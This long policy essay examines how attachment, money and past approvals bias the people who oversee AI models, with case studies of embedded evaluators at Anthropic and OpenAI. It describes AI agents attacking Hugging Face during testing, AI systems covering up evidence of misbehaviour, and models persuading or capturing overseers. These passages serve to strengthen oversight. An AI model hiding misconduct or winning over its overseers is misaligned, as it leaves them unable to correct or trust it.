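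Testimony won't help much if the three doubters make the decision, since they have already formed the opposite view. It would be better to give the decision to people who have no opinion of the system yet, and to require written reasons if they reject what most reviewers told them. A small company may have nobody suitable, in which case it is probably better to keep all ten reviewers and record the basis for each vote than to let the three doubters decide alone.

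Financial conflicts call for more caution, because Section 208 treats giving advice as taking part in a matter. An AI company could reasonably adopt a slightly different rule. A reviewer with a large shareholding could hand over test records, which others can verify by rerunning the tests, but should not recommend whether to release the system.

### When the attached person has noticed something true

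Affection can make a person more observant. A nurse who is fond of a patient may be the first to notice that he is in pain, because she spends more time with him and pays closer attention. Similarly, an evaluator who likes a model may notice that its answers become erratic after several hours of hostile questioning, which colleagues who run only a short set of tests could miss. Her finding would be useful for safety regardless of how she felt about the model.

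She might also believe that the erratic answers are a sign of distress, and that the company should stop the hostile tests for the model's sake. There is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer. A system trained on human writing can generate a moving description of distress whether or not it feels anything, so the description is weak evidence, however much sympathy she feels for the model. But her colleagues have no better way to settle the question, and their lack of sympathy doesn't show that she is wrong. The company also has a financial reason to hope that she is wrong.

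The Office of Government Ethics says its rule on relationships does not require officials to stay out of a matter because of their political, religious or moral views. By that standard, evaluators could make decisions about models whether they believed that models may have interests that matter morally or were certain that they have none. Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was a person would not have disqualified him. A company that recused only evaluators who held the first view would be choosing an answer to the moral question while claiming to remove bias.

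The company can examine her concern without giving her the final decision on safety. She could describe the pattern to colleagues who have no part in the release, and they could check whether it recurs and whether gentler tests would find the same faults. Her concern and the safety decision often won't conflict. For example, the company could cut off the model's tools because of the four runs and also stop the hostile tests.

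An overseer's attachment to a model could conflict with her job if engineers wanted to retrain it to remove a dangerous fault and she believed that retraining would harm it. She would then be acting as the model's advocate. Section 455 bars a judge from deciding a case in which he once served as a lawyer, because an advocate has already taken a side. Courts still listen to advocates before deciding, and the company should let her argue the model's case to whoever decides whether to retrain it.

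## Outside evaluators inside AI companies in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let staff from outside organisations work inside the companies and assess their models. Two of the organisations, METR and Transluce, accept no payment for the work, which avoids the most obvious financial conflict. But embedded evaluators still share offices with the people whose work they assess, and they need the company's goodwill to come back.

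An embedded evaluator can't restrict a model or delay its release. She influences those decisions mainly through what she reports to the company and the public. Attachment would do the most harm by making her reluctant to publish an unwelcome finding. If her organisation rotated or recused her, she would no longer influence the report.

### METR's six staff at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic said it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but Reuters reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*,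 which relays a TechCrunch report.

METR can publish its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in a few narrow categories, but METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These terms are much better than those METR accepted from OpenAI four months earlier. When METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post.

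Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and so far only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

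That gives SecureBio a reason to make a good impression on the company it is reviewing. If it wrote a harsh review and stayed in the lowest tier, outsiders couldn't tell whether the review was the reason. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by publishing its promotion criteria before it reads the review.

Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners is fair about access, but unlike a bank, Anthropic chose its evaluator, METR. Some senior bank examiners can also stay at one bank only for a limited time, and neither Reuters nor UA.News mentions such a limit for METR's staff.

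Jacob Krell, a director at the security firm Suzu Labs, made a different objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners and rotating staff, and that six people can't audit a leading AI developer. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell was worried about workload, but a small team is also harder to rotate. If METR replaced two of the six each year, a third of the team would always be new to Anthropic. Recusing one person could also leave nobody who understood her part of the work.

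### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access" to his company too. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

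Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims about models covertly trying to undermine OpenAI's intentions: that training did not encourage such attempts, that demanding tests do not provoke them, that none have occurred while OpenAI's staff were using the models, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

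Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Goodfire, which analyses models' internal workings, will monitor training runs and help fix problems in them.

The terms differ from one organisation to another, as these four examples show.

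| Evaluator and company | Length of work | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Reuters gives no end date | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of one chapter | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | One report, covering released models only; OpenAI may request redactions |

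Critics said OpenAI's programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carried the NPR story, OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

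Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Mother Jones discloses a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. But Transluce, which has an incentive to present its agreement favourably, also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

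The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that OpenAI had not kept the promise. None of the four organisations will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly committed to far more.

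OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Anthropic had given METR much wider access a month earlier, so the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less, though a company may well want to start cautiously with outsiders who will see its most sensitive work.

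### Access and familiarity

Wider access would help evaluators find faults, but it could also increase their attachment to the company. An evaluator who can talk to anyone at Anthropic will hear about problems that nobody wrote down. She will also eat lunch with the people who caused them and learn about the pressures they work under. After a year, she may describe a serious lapse as an understandable mistake by a busy team.

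OpenAI's restrictions don't solve this problem. An approved list limits how many employees an evaluator meets, but it also lets the company choose them. If OpenAI chose friendly, persuasive people who believed in its safety work, she might become more sympathetic to the company than if she had met everyone, including its internal critics.

Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week in July. If the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives an evaluator who needs many confirmations a reason to stay on good terms with the people who provide them.

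An evaluation organisation could keep the benefits of close contact by leaving the final judgement to someone who doesn't work at the company. The embedded staff would gather evidence and write a first draft. A colleague who had never met the company's engineers would then read the evidence and decide how serious each finding was. The company's confidentiality rules would have to let that colleague see the unredacted evidence, which might be difficult to negotiate.

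### Who chooses the evaluators and invites them back

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest issues, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Some screening is reasonable, since OpenAI would not want to show unreleased models to somebody whose husband works for a competitor.

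But a company is more likely to notice conflicts that could hurt it. It has an obvious reason to object to a former employee who left after a dispute, and much less reason to object to an evaluator who admires its work and hopes to be hired. If it rejected only people like the former employee, it would end up with a more sympathetic team even if it never selected for sympathy. The U.S. Supreme Court had a similar worry in *Caperton*, where a company's chairman had in effect picked the judge for his own case.

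Transluce will publicly report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. It could also report how many of its staff OpenAI rejected and on what general grounds. Transluce can take disagreements about its conditions to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the foundation linked to OpenAI. A committee independent of the executives would be a better judge of an evaluator's suitability than the managers whose work she will assess.

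In six weeks, Transluce's staff have little time to grow fond of a model or its makers, but also little time to learn how OpenAI's tests work. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access from OpenAI, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its first report while OpenAI is deciding how much access to give it for the next assessment.

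Company auditors are in a similar position when they hope for reappointment. OpenAI could reduce the pressure by committing to the second assessment, and to the access it will provide, before reading the first report. Nothing suggests that Transluce would soften its findings, and it will give the committee a complete, unredacted version. But a series of short visits that each require the company's consent could make an organisation more cautious than a single long visit would.

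Replacing individual evaluators also leaves their organisation's relationship with the company in place. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since March 2023. An evaluator who joined METR last month has no history with Anthropic, but her employer has worked with the company for more than three years. In March 2026, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage. It then published reviews of part of Anthropic's February risk report in May and two parts of the August risk report in October and November.

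This history is useful. For its May review, METR drew on answers to more than two dozen questions and on a version of Anthropic's report with five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It also tried to mark the conclusions that relied on non-public evidence, which helps readers see which ones they can't check for themselves. If AI companies adopted the European Union's basic ten-year limit for audit firms, METR could continue its reviews until 2033. A shorter limit would force the companies to find other organisations capable of the same work.

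### Payments, partnerships and later jobs

METR probably has enough money to risk offending an AI company. It raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months before August 2026. It could use this money to pay for the model use that developers give it for free, but it can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses.

OpenAI pays Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. This is a minor benefit if Transluce uses them only for the assessment. Transluce will disclose the conditions of its work using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can then judge those conditions, but disclosure doesn't remove whatever pressure they create.

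In September Anthropic announced that it was working on an agreement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, under which Faculty would test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture also partners with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it benefits when its clients trust Claude, even if Faculty's evaluators have no part in that work.

Anthropic's condition is that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture might easily meet this condition because Anthropic accounts for only a small part of its business, but Accenture could still lose money if Faculty published a damaging report. Rotating Faculty's evaluators wouldn't help, since the replacements would have the same employer. A ban on selling other services, like the one Moore and colleagues wanted for auditors, would have to cover evaluators' parent companies.

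OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information relayed by thezvi. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but its owners now know that the company Goodfire is assessing might pay billions for their business.

OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience for Goodfire's work, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire helps fix a training run and later assesses the resulting model, it will be judging its own repairs. It will have a professional stake in the model's success, like an evaluator who signed an earlier approval.

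METR could face this problem too. In 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI and METR have tentatively agreed on a second, broader assessment. If OpenAI fixes the weaknesses the way the first team suggested and the same people assess the fixes, they might be slow to notice any that don't work.

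Recusal would take little effort here. METR could send people who had no part in the first exercise and let the original team answer their questions. The newcomers could start from the earlier findings and would have no advice of their own to defend.

An evaluator might also hope to work for the company later. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Transluce's post doesn't mention later employment or rotation. The American cooling-off law for bank examiners would be a poor model because its two-month threshold would exempt an evaluator who led a six-week assessment and resigned the next day to join the developer. A rule for embedded evaluators should probably apply to anyone who helped write a report, however short their visit.

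### When AI agents do the reading

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another nonprofit, investigated. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They acknowledged in their report that they had so much material to review that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents.

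The investigators said these agents had much worse judgement and were much less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, missed key details, or was very hard to understand. The investigators clearly weren't attached to the agents, but used them because they couldn't have read everything themselves. An overseer can therefore depend on AI without trusting it much, and replacing her with someone more sceptical won't reduce the amount there is to read.

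Suppose investigators have 10,000 transcripts of agents at work, 100 of which show serious misconduct. They ask an AI system to find those 100. It flags 200 transcripts, including 80 of the serious ones. The investigators read all 200 and discard the false alarms, but 20 serious cases remain among the 9,800 transcripts that no human has read.

If the investigators read a random 500 of the remaining transcripts, they have about a 35% chance of finding none of the 20. They would need to read nearly 1,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 350 hours. Three people working eight-hour days for six days have only 144 hours between them.

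Suppose a second team replaces the first and uses the same AI system in the same way. It will probably miss most of the same 20 cases, because the misses come from the system's blind spots rather than anyone's loyalty. Its agreement with the first team would then look like independent confirmation. A team using a different developer's system would have a better chance of finding the missed cases, although systems trained on similar data may share some weaknesses.

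More troubling, the AI system doing the reading may be the one under investigation, or a closely related one. It might misinterpret evidence in the same way as the agents that produced it, or try to hide their misconduct. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies treat the tools for observing them as critical to security. An evaluator who uses free tokens from a developer to analyse that developer's models should at least check a sample with another company's system.

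Some of this dependence arises because companies give investigators so little time. An organisation could also plant transcripts with known faults among the real ones and measure how many its AI system finds, much as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests testing people with canaries. If the system found only half, the investigators would know that their report was based on an incomplete reading and could ask for more time.

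### The people who approve releases

Embedded evaluators face more questions about their independence than the executives who receive their reports. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's risk assessments, but they could not meet its conditions for outside reviewers because they work there.

When OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they must consider only the company's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This requirement is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured before they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, considers it the most important of the 20.

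This duty sets out what directors should consider, but it depends on them noticing when something else is influencing them. A director who had publicly championed a model could sincerely believe that releasing it served humanity, but in *Caperton* a judge's sincerity was not enough to let him stay on the case. OpenAI could add a rule that directors who have promoted a model, or negotiated a major contract that depends on it, must leave decisions about its safety to the other directors.

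Senior executives are harder to recuse because very few people have the authority to take their place. A chief executive has an interest in nearly every important release, so a strict rule would exclude him from most release decisions. A company could instead let him propose a release and require a separate body to approve it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. If executives can ignore a report without giving reasons, it makes little difference whether its writers were attached to the company.

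### Limited mandates and separate roles

Few published proposals deal with attachment directly, but some would limit it indirectly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends task rotation, which would suit people who read transcripts all day. Under such a rotation, an embedded evaluator could spend some days testing a model without AI assistance, so that she could still tell when her tools were wrong.

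The legal scholar Johann Laux has proposed limited mandates for people who oversee AI systems. He takes the idea from democratic government, which limits officials' terms because any of them might prove unreliable. As with rotation, an overseer can be replaced under a limited mandate without being accused of anything.

The effect of a limited mandate depends heavily on who can renew it. An elected official who wants another term has to please the voters she is supposed to serve, but an embedded evaluator may have to please the company she is assessing, so a short renewable mandate could make her more lenient. A single longer term that the company could neither cut short nor renew would avoid this. Anthropic could give its Responsible Scaling Officer a similar term, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could choose the successor.

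A proposal on an online forum would go further and give staff in direct contact with a new model no authority over it. Separating these roles would work best for decisions a company can make slowly, such as whether to release a model. During a test, the person watching the model may be the only one who can stop it in time. A company could let her halt the test immediately but require someone else to approve its restart. If she were attached to the model, she might still be slow to halt the test, but she couldn't restart it just because she found the model's explanation convincing.

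## What the cases share, and where an AI system differs

Auditors, regulators and courts have been removing overseers for decades, but for different reasons and after very different lengths of time, and few have checked whether it helps. Anyone who writes a limited mandate for AI evaluators will still be tempted to copy them.

| Overseers | What triggers removal | Longest term | What the organisation loses | Evidence that removal helps |
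|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit partners | The calendar | 5 or 7 years | Knowledge of the client | Moderate but mixed; corrections rose around handovers in China |
| Audit firms in the EU | The calendar | 10 years, extendable to 20 or 24 | A whole firm's knowledge of the client | Weak |
| Leaders of large-bank examination teams | The calendar | Usually 5 years | Knowledge of the bank | Weak; reviewers studied policies rather than results |
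| Resident inspectors at nuclear plants | The calendar | 10 years | One or two years of learning the plant, and staff who resign | Weak; no comparison of early and late inspections |
| FAA airline supervisors | A manager's decision | No general limit | Knowledge of the airline's fleet and systems | One serious case |
| Loan officers in Argentina | The calendar, loosely enforced | About 3 years | A relationship with the borrower | Strong, but for expecting a successor |
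| Judges and officials | A conflict of interest | None | One person's judgement on one matter | Legal argument, with little measurement |
| Embedded AI evaluators | The end of an agreement | 6 weeks and 4 months in two OpenAI agreements | Knowledge of the company's systems | None yet |

Nobody in these cases set the limit by measuring how quickly overseers lose their independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lengthened its limit in 1998 to save money and in 2025 to fill vacancies. European countries can double the limit for an audit firm that wins a competitive bid. An AI company that adopted a five-year or ten-year term from one of these professions would be copying a limit that was a compromise over budgets and staffing.

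Most of these organisations use the calendar to deal with affection and recusal to deal with money. Their conflict-of-interest rules seldom mention past approvals.

The evidence is better on past approvals than on affection. Banks in California and India recognised more bad loans after their leaders changed, and loan officers in Argentina hid bad news about loans they had helped to make. The evidence on affection consists only of surveys in which auditors described their own feelings and experiments in which robots pleaded to be left on. The case for removing someone is therefore stronger when she has an earlier decision to defend than when she is merely fond of what she oversees.

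In Argentina and China, much of the improvement came before the handover, which is a reason to announce the date well ahead.

### How long a term should last

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff between learning and attachment. Suppose a new evaluator starts with half the skill she needs and learns the rest quickly, while her independence starts complete and fades slowly. After *t* months, her skill is 1 − 0.5e^(−t/3) and her independence is e^(−t/24). Her usefulness as an overseer is the product of the two, because she is useless if she understands nothing or would never act against the model.

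Her usefulness rises from 0.50 on her first day to a peak of 0.74 at about four and a half months. By then she has 89% of the skill she needs and 83% of her independence. After two years her skill is almost perfect, but her usefulness has fallen to 0.37.

The company shouldn't replace her when her usefulness peaks, because her successor would start again at 0.50. It does better to keep her until her usefulness has dropped to the average for her whole term. Eight-month terms are close to the best possible, averaging about 0.69, compared with about 0.64 for three-month terms and 0.58 for two-year terms. The exact date matters little, since terms of six or ten months also average about 0.69 and one-year terms average 0.68.

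Very short visits do badly. A six-week visit, like Transluce's at OpenAI, would average 0.58, about the same as a two-year term. The follow-up assessment would take about eight weeks, according to thezvi, and would average only 0.60. These figures may be too low for Transluce's staff, who evaluate models for a living and so presumably arrive with more than half the skill they need.

Changing the assumptions moves the best term by different amounts.

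| Assumption | When usefulness peaks | Best term | Average usefulness over that term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 4.5 months | 8 months | 0.69 |
| She learns half as fast | 5.5 months | 9 months | 0.61 |
| She becomes attached half as fast | 6.4 months | 12 months | 0.77 |
| She becomes attached twice as fast | 2.7 months | 5 months | 0.61 |
| She starts with no skill | 6.6 months | 13 months | 0.57 |

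Slower learning hardly changes the best term. A slow learner needs longer to make her training worthwhile, but she has lost much of her independence by the time she has learned the job. If she learned at a quarter of the original speed, the best term would be back to about eight months, with an average usefulness of only 0.53. The best term depends much more on what a newcomer can do on her first day. A company that gives her a month's overlap with her predecessor, good records and practice on an older model can use shorter terms.

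Nobody has measured how quickly AI evaluators become attached to the systems they oversee. The nearest evidence is a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, cited in Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Their relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually but differed substantially from person to person. If evaluators differ as much, any single rotation term will be too long for some and too short for others.

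The averages also weight every month equally, but evaluators make their biggest decisions around releases. If a handover falls a week before a release, the company will be relying on someone whose usefulness is barely above 0.50. It could avoid this by setting handover dates well ahead and postponing any that fall too close to a release, as long as someone other than the evaluator decides on the delay.

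### When rotation backfires

This calculation assumes that an overseer's bias grows with time. If she is just as likely to give in to the system on her first day as in her second year, rotation increases the number of people the system could influence.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system has a 5% chance of winning over each new overseer, however long she stays. A company that keeps one overseer runs a 5% risk, while a company that goes through twelve in succession runs a 46% risk that the system wins over at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹²).

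Rotation does not change the expected time under a captured overseer. A single overseer with a 5% chance of being captured for all twelve terms averages 0.6 captured terms, and twelve overseers who each have a 5% chance of being captured for one term average the same total. Rotation spreads this risk over more people and limits each failure to one term.

The danger depends on whether the next overseer can undo the damage. If a captured evaluator records a serious fault as minor, her successor can reopen it. But if she approves a public release of the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. One captured overseer in twelve is then enough to cause permanent damage, and the company would be safer if it had fewer overseers or required a second signature.

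Requiring two independent approvals in each term reduces the risk over twelve terms from 46% to about 3%, because the chance that the system wins over both approvers in any one term is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. This reduction depends on the approvers being independent. If the second approver gives in half the time when the first one does, the risk is 26%. If the same argument always works on both, the risk is 46%, the same as with one approver.

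A second approver also makes a safe system harder to approve. If each approver wrongly refuses one sound request in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, the company will wrongly refuse 19% of sound requests. It could reasonably accept that rate for irreversible decisions and reject it for a small change in permissions.

### An experiment on AI persuasion

The 5% figure is a guess. A real estimate would require knowing how persuasive AI systems are and how well overseers with training resist them. There is now good evidence on the first.

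*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers published their plans in advance. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Some talked to an AI model instructed to persuade them and others to a human persuader, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

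The researchers tried to give the humans every advantage. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research each and offered a top prize of £1,000. Compared with the control conversation, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The AI models averaged about 13.

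Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points in the same experiment.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers restricted it to messages of human length and speed, and it then tied with the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restrictions reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that its advantage came largely from the amount of information it delivered. Accuracy seemed to matter much less, since true and false claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion,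 and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

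These participants were online volunteers, not overseers. They lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and they didn't know that their partner might be an AI instructed to persuade them. An evaluator knows she is talking to a model, can check its claims against the test records, and has professional reasons to distrust it. Knowing more about the subject may also help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

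On the other hand, the participants talked to the AI for only 15 minutes, while an evaluator may talk to a model every day for months. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is still an open question whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The experiments therefore can't show whether the chance of winning over a trained evaluator is 0.5%, 5% or 20%.

These findings suggest that a model could influence a newcomer on her first day, when rotation offers no protection. They also suggest that time away would help, because most of the effect disappeared within months. An evaluator who returned after six months might have forgotten the model's arguments, but her signature would still be on the earlier assessment.

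A company could also limit how much the model writes to its overseers. If the evaluator asked the model about the four password runs, the company could limit the answer to fifty words and require her to check each claim before asking for more. A short false explanation might still convince her, but she would have fewer claims to check. *LLM Wardens* (2026) proposes having another AI model watch such a conversation and help the person resist an adversary with a hidden goal. The second model would need different weaknesses from the first, or the same argument might convince both.

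### Models that last for months

Banks and power stations last for decades, so a regulator can move an examiner after five years and expect the bank to still be there for her successor. Developers replace AI models far sooner. By Wu's count, GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default model for 451 of them. Only the original default model lasted as long. Even so, GPT-4o was the default for less than fifteen months, so a five-year limit on working with one model would never have removed anyone.

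The model also changed during that time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering, and by September its system could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive conversation. Anyone writing a rule that counts an evaluator's months with "GPT-4o" would have to decide whether the count restarts after each update. It is simpler to count her time with a family of models, or with the team that builds them.

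Models are in use for short periods, so an evaluator may not have time to grow attached to one before it is replaced. That could make rotation unnecessary, depending on whether any attachment she has begun to form carries over to the next model.

### Whether a successor model inherits the attachment

The people who protested against the loss of GPT-4o did not transfer their affection to GPT-5. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Wu analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep the older model and concluded that a technical successor does not necessarily replace the original for its users. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, and about 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as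 work.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports the same reaction from users, who called the newer models "cold" and "soulless". A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning and said of the earlier model, "That bond is gone."

This evidence comes from people who had a reason to complain. Users who were fond of GPT-4o and then grew equally fond of GPT-5 wouldn't have joined a campaign to bring GPT-4o back, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. The posts show that users can stay attached to the old model, but not how often they do.

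Whether an evaluator's attachment carries over to a new version may depend on how she thinks of the model. Lai describes earlier research on Soulmate, a companion service that shut down. Some users tried to recreate their companion on another service because they thought its personality could move, while others mourned the loss as a death. An evaluator may transfer her loyalty more easily if the developer gives each new version the same name and a similar character.

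An evaluator who misses an old model could become biased against the new one, and might treat small faults in it as proof that the company made a mistake. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition of objectivity is useful here because it also excludes antagonism. Staff can dislike the old model too. Wu reports that one member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped that it "dies soon". That person may have had good evidence that the model was unsafe, so the hostility alone doesn't prove bias.

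Other kinds of attachment pass to the next model much more easily. The evaluator's shares are worth the same whichever model she tests. If the new model is built on the old one, the argument that it is safe may rely on her earlier approval, which she still has a reason to defend. Replacing a model therefore partly substitutes for rotation when the attachment is affection, but hardly at all when it comes from money or past decisions.

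### One model, many overseers

A bank's chief executive has time to build relationships with only so many examiners, but a model can talk to the evaluator, her successor, her manager and the executive who approves the release on the same morning. If one argument persuades all of them, their approvals are not independent judgments.

An airline inspector who moves to another carrier stops visiting the first one's hangars, but an evaluator who moves to another model stays in contact with the first if she keeps using it as an assistant. Her successor may also have used it for a year before taking the job.

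But a model's ability to hold many conversations also lets a company question identical copies of it separately, which a bank supervisor cannot do with a manager. The company can show ten fresh copies the records of the four runs and ask each for an explanation. If they give ten different but plausible explanations, the one that reassured the evaluator was weak evidence. Consistent answers would be slightly more reassuring, although all ten copies could be wrong in the same way.

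### What the model remembers

A bank's managers remember which examiner cared about lending and which one never checked the overtime records. A model usually starts each conversation without such information about its overseers, but its developer can give it access to notes from earlier conversations or train it on transcripts of them.

If the model can consult notes on eight months of conversations with the evaluator, it could adapt its explanations to the kind of argument she accepts, even if nobody intended this, much as the Florida restaurants adapted to their inspectors' habits. Her successor will start out knowing almost nothing about the model, while the model may already have information about how evaluators work.

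The company can erase the model's notes on a departing overseer, a remedy no regulator has ever had. It can give the successor a copy of the model without those notes and keep the full logs for the people who supervise both employees. It can also run the same tests with and without the notes. If the model behaves better when it has information about the person testing it, the departing overseer's results are a poor guide to how it will behave with strangers.

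Training is harder to reverse. If the developer trains the next version on transcripts of the evaluator's conversations, deleting the notes won't remove what the new version has learned about her. The developer should keep those transcripts out of its training data.

### Too few people to rotate

Rotation requires replacements, and a cooling-off period increases how many are needed. If each evaluator serves eight months and then has to stay away for two years, every post needs four people, one working and three waiting. Six posts, the number METR has filled at Anthropic, would need 24 people, or 18 with one-year terms and 12 with two-year terms.

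The same few organisations already evaluate AI companies' systems repeatedly. METR has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025, and in early 2026 one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the company's internal system for monitoring AI agents, according to METR. METR also has one of the four places in OpenAI's programme. Anthropic is talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, according to Reuters, so the pool may eventually grow.

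Until it does, strict rules could leave posts empty or filled by novices. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag that the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. Adding evaluators would also make rotation easier.

Sending evaluators from one developer to another would use the same people more efficiently. An evaluator who had spent a year at Anthropic could move to OpenAI and bring her general skill, so she would start well above 0.50. The companies would have to trust her with both sets of secrets, and they might hesitate to let in a competitor's former evaluator.

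### Comparing the options

Taking someone off the job is only one way to limit the effect of her attachment. The alternatives suit different sources of bias.

| Option | Bias it suits best | What the company keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Affection that grows slowly | Notes, and her help during an overlap | No protection against quick persuasion or shareholdings |
| Case-by-case recusal | Shares, relatives or an earlier approval | Her work on everything else | Somebody has to notice the conflict |
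| Advice without a vote | Affection in an expert who is hard to replace | Nearly all her knowledge | Her advice may carry the bias |
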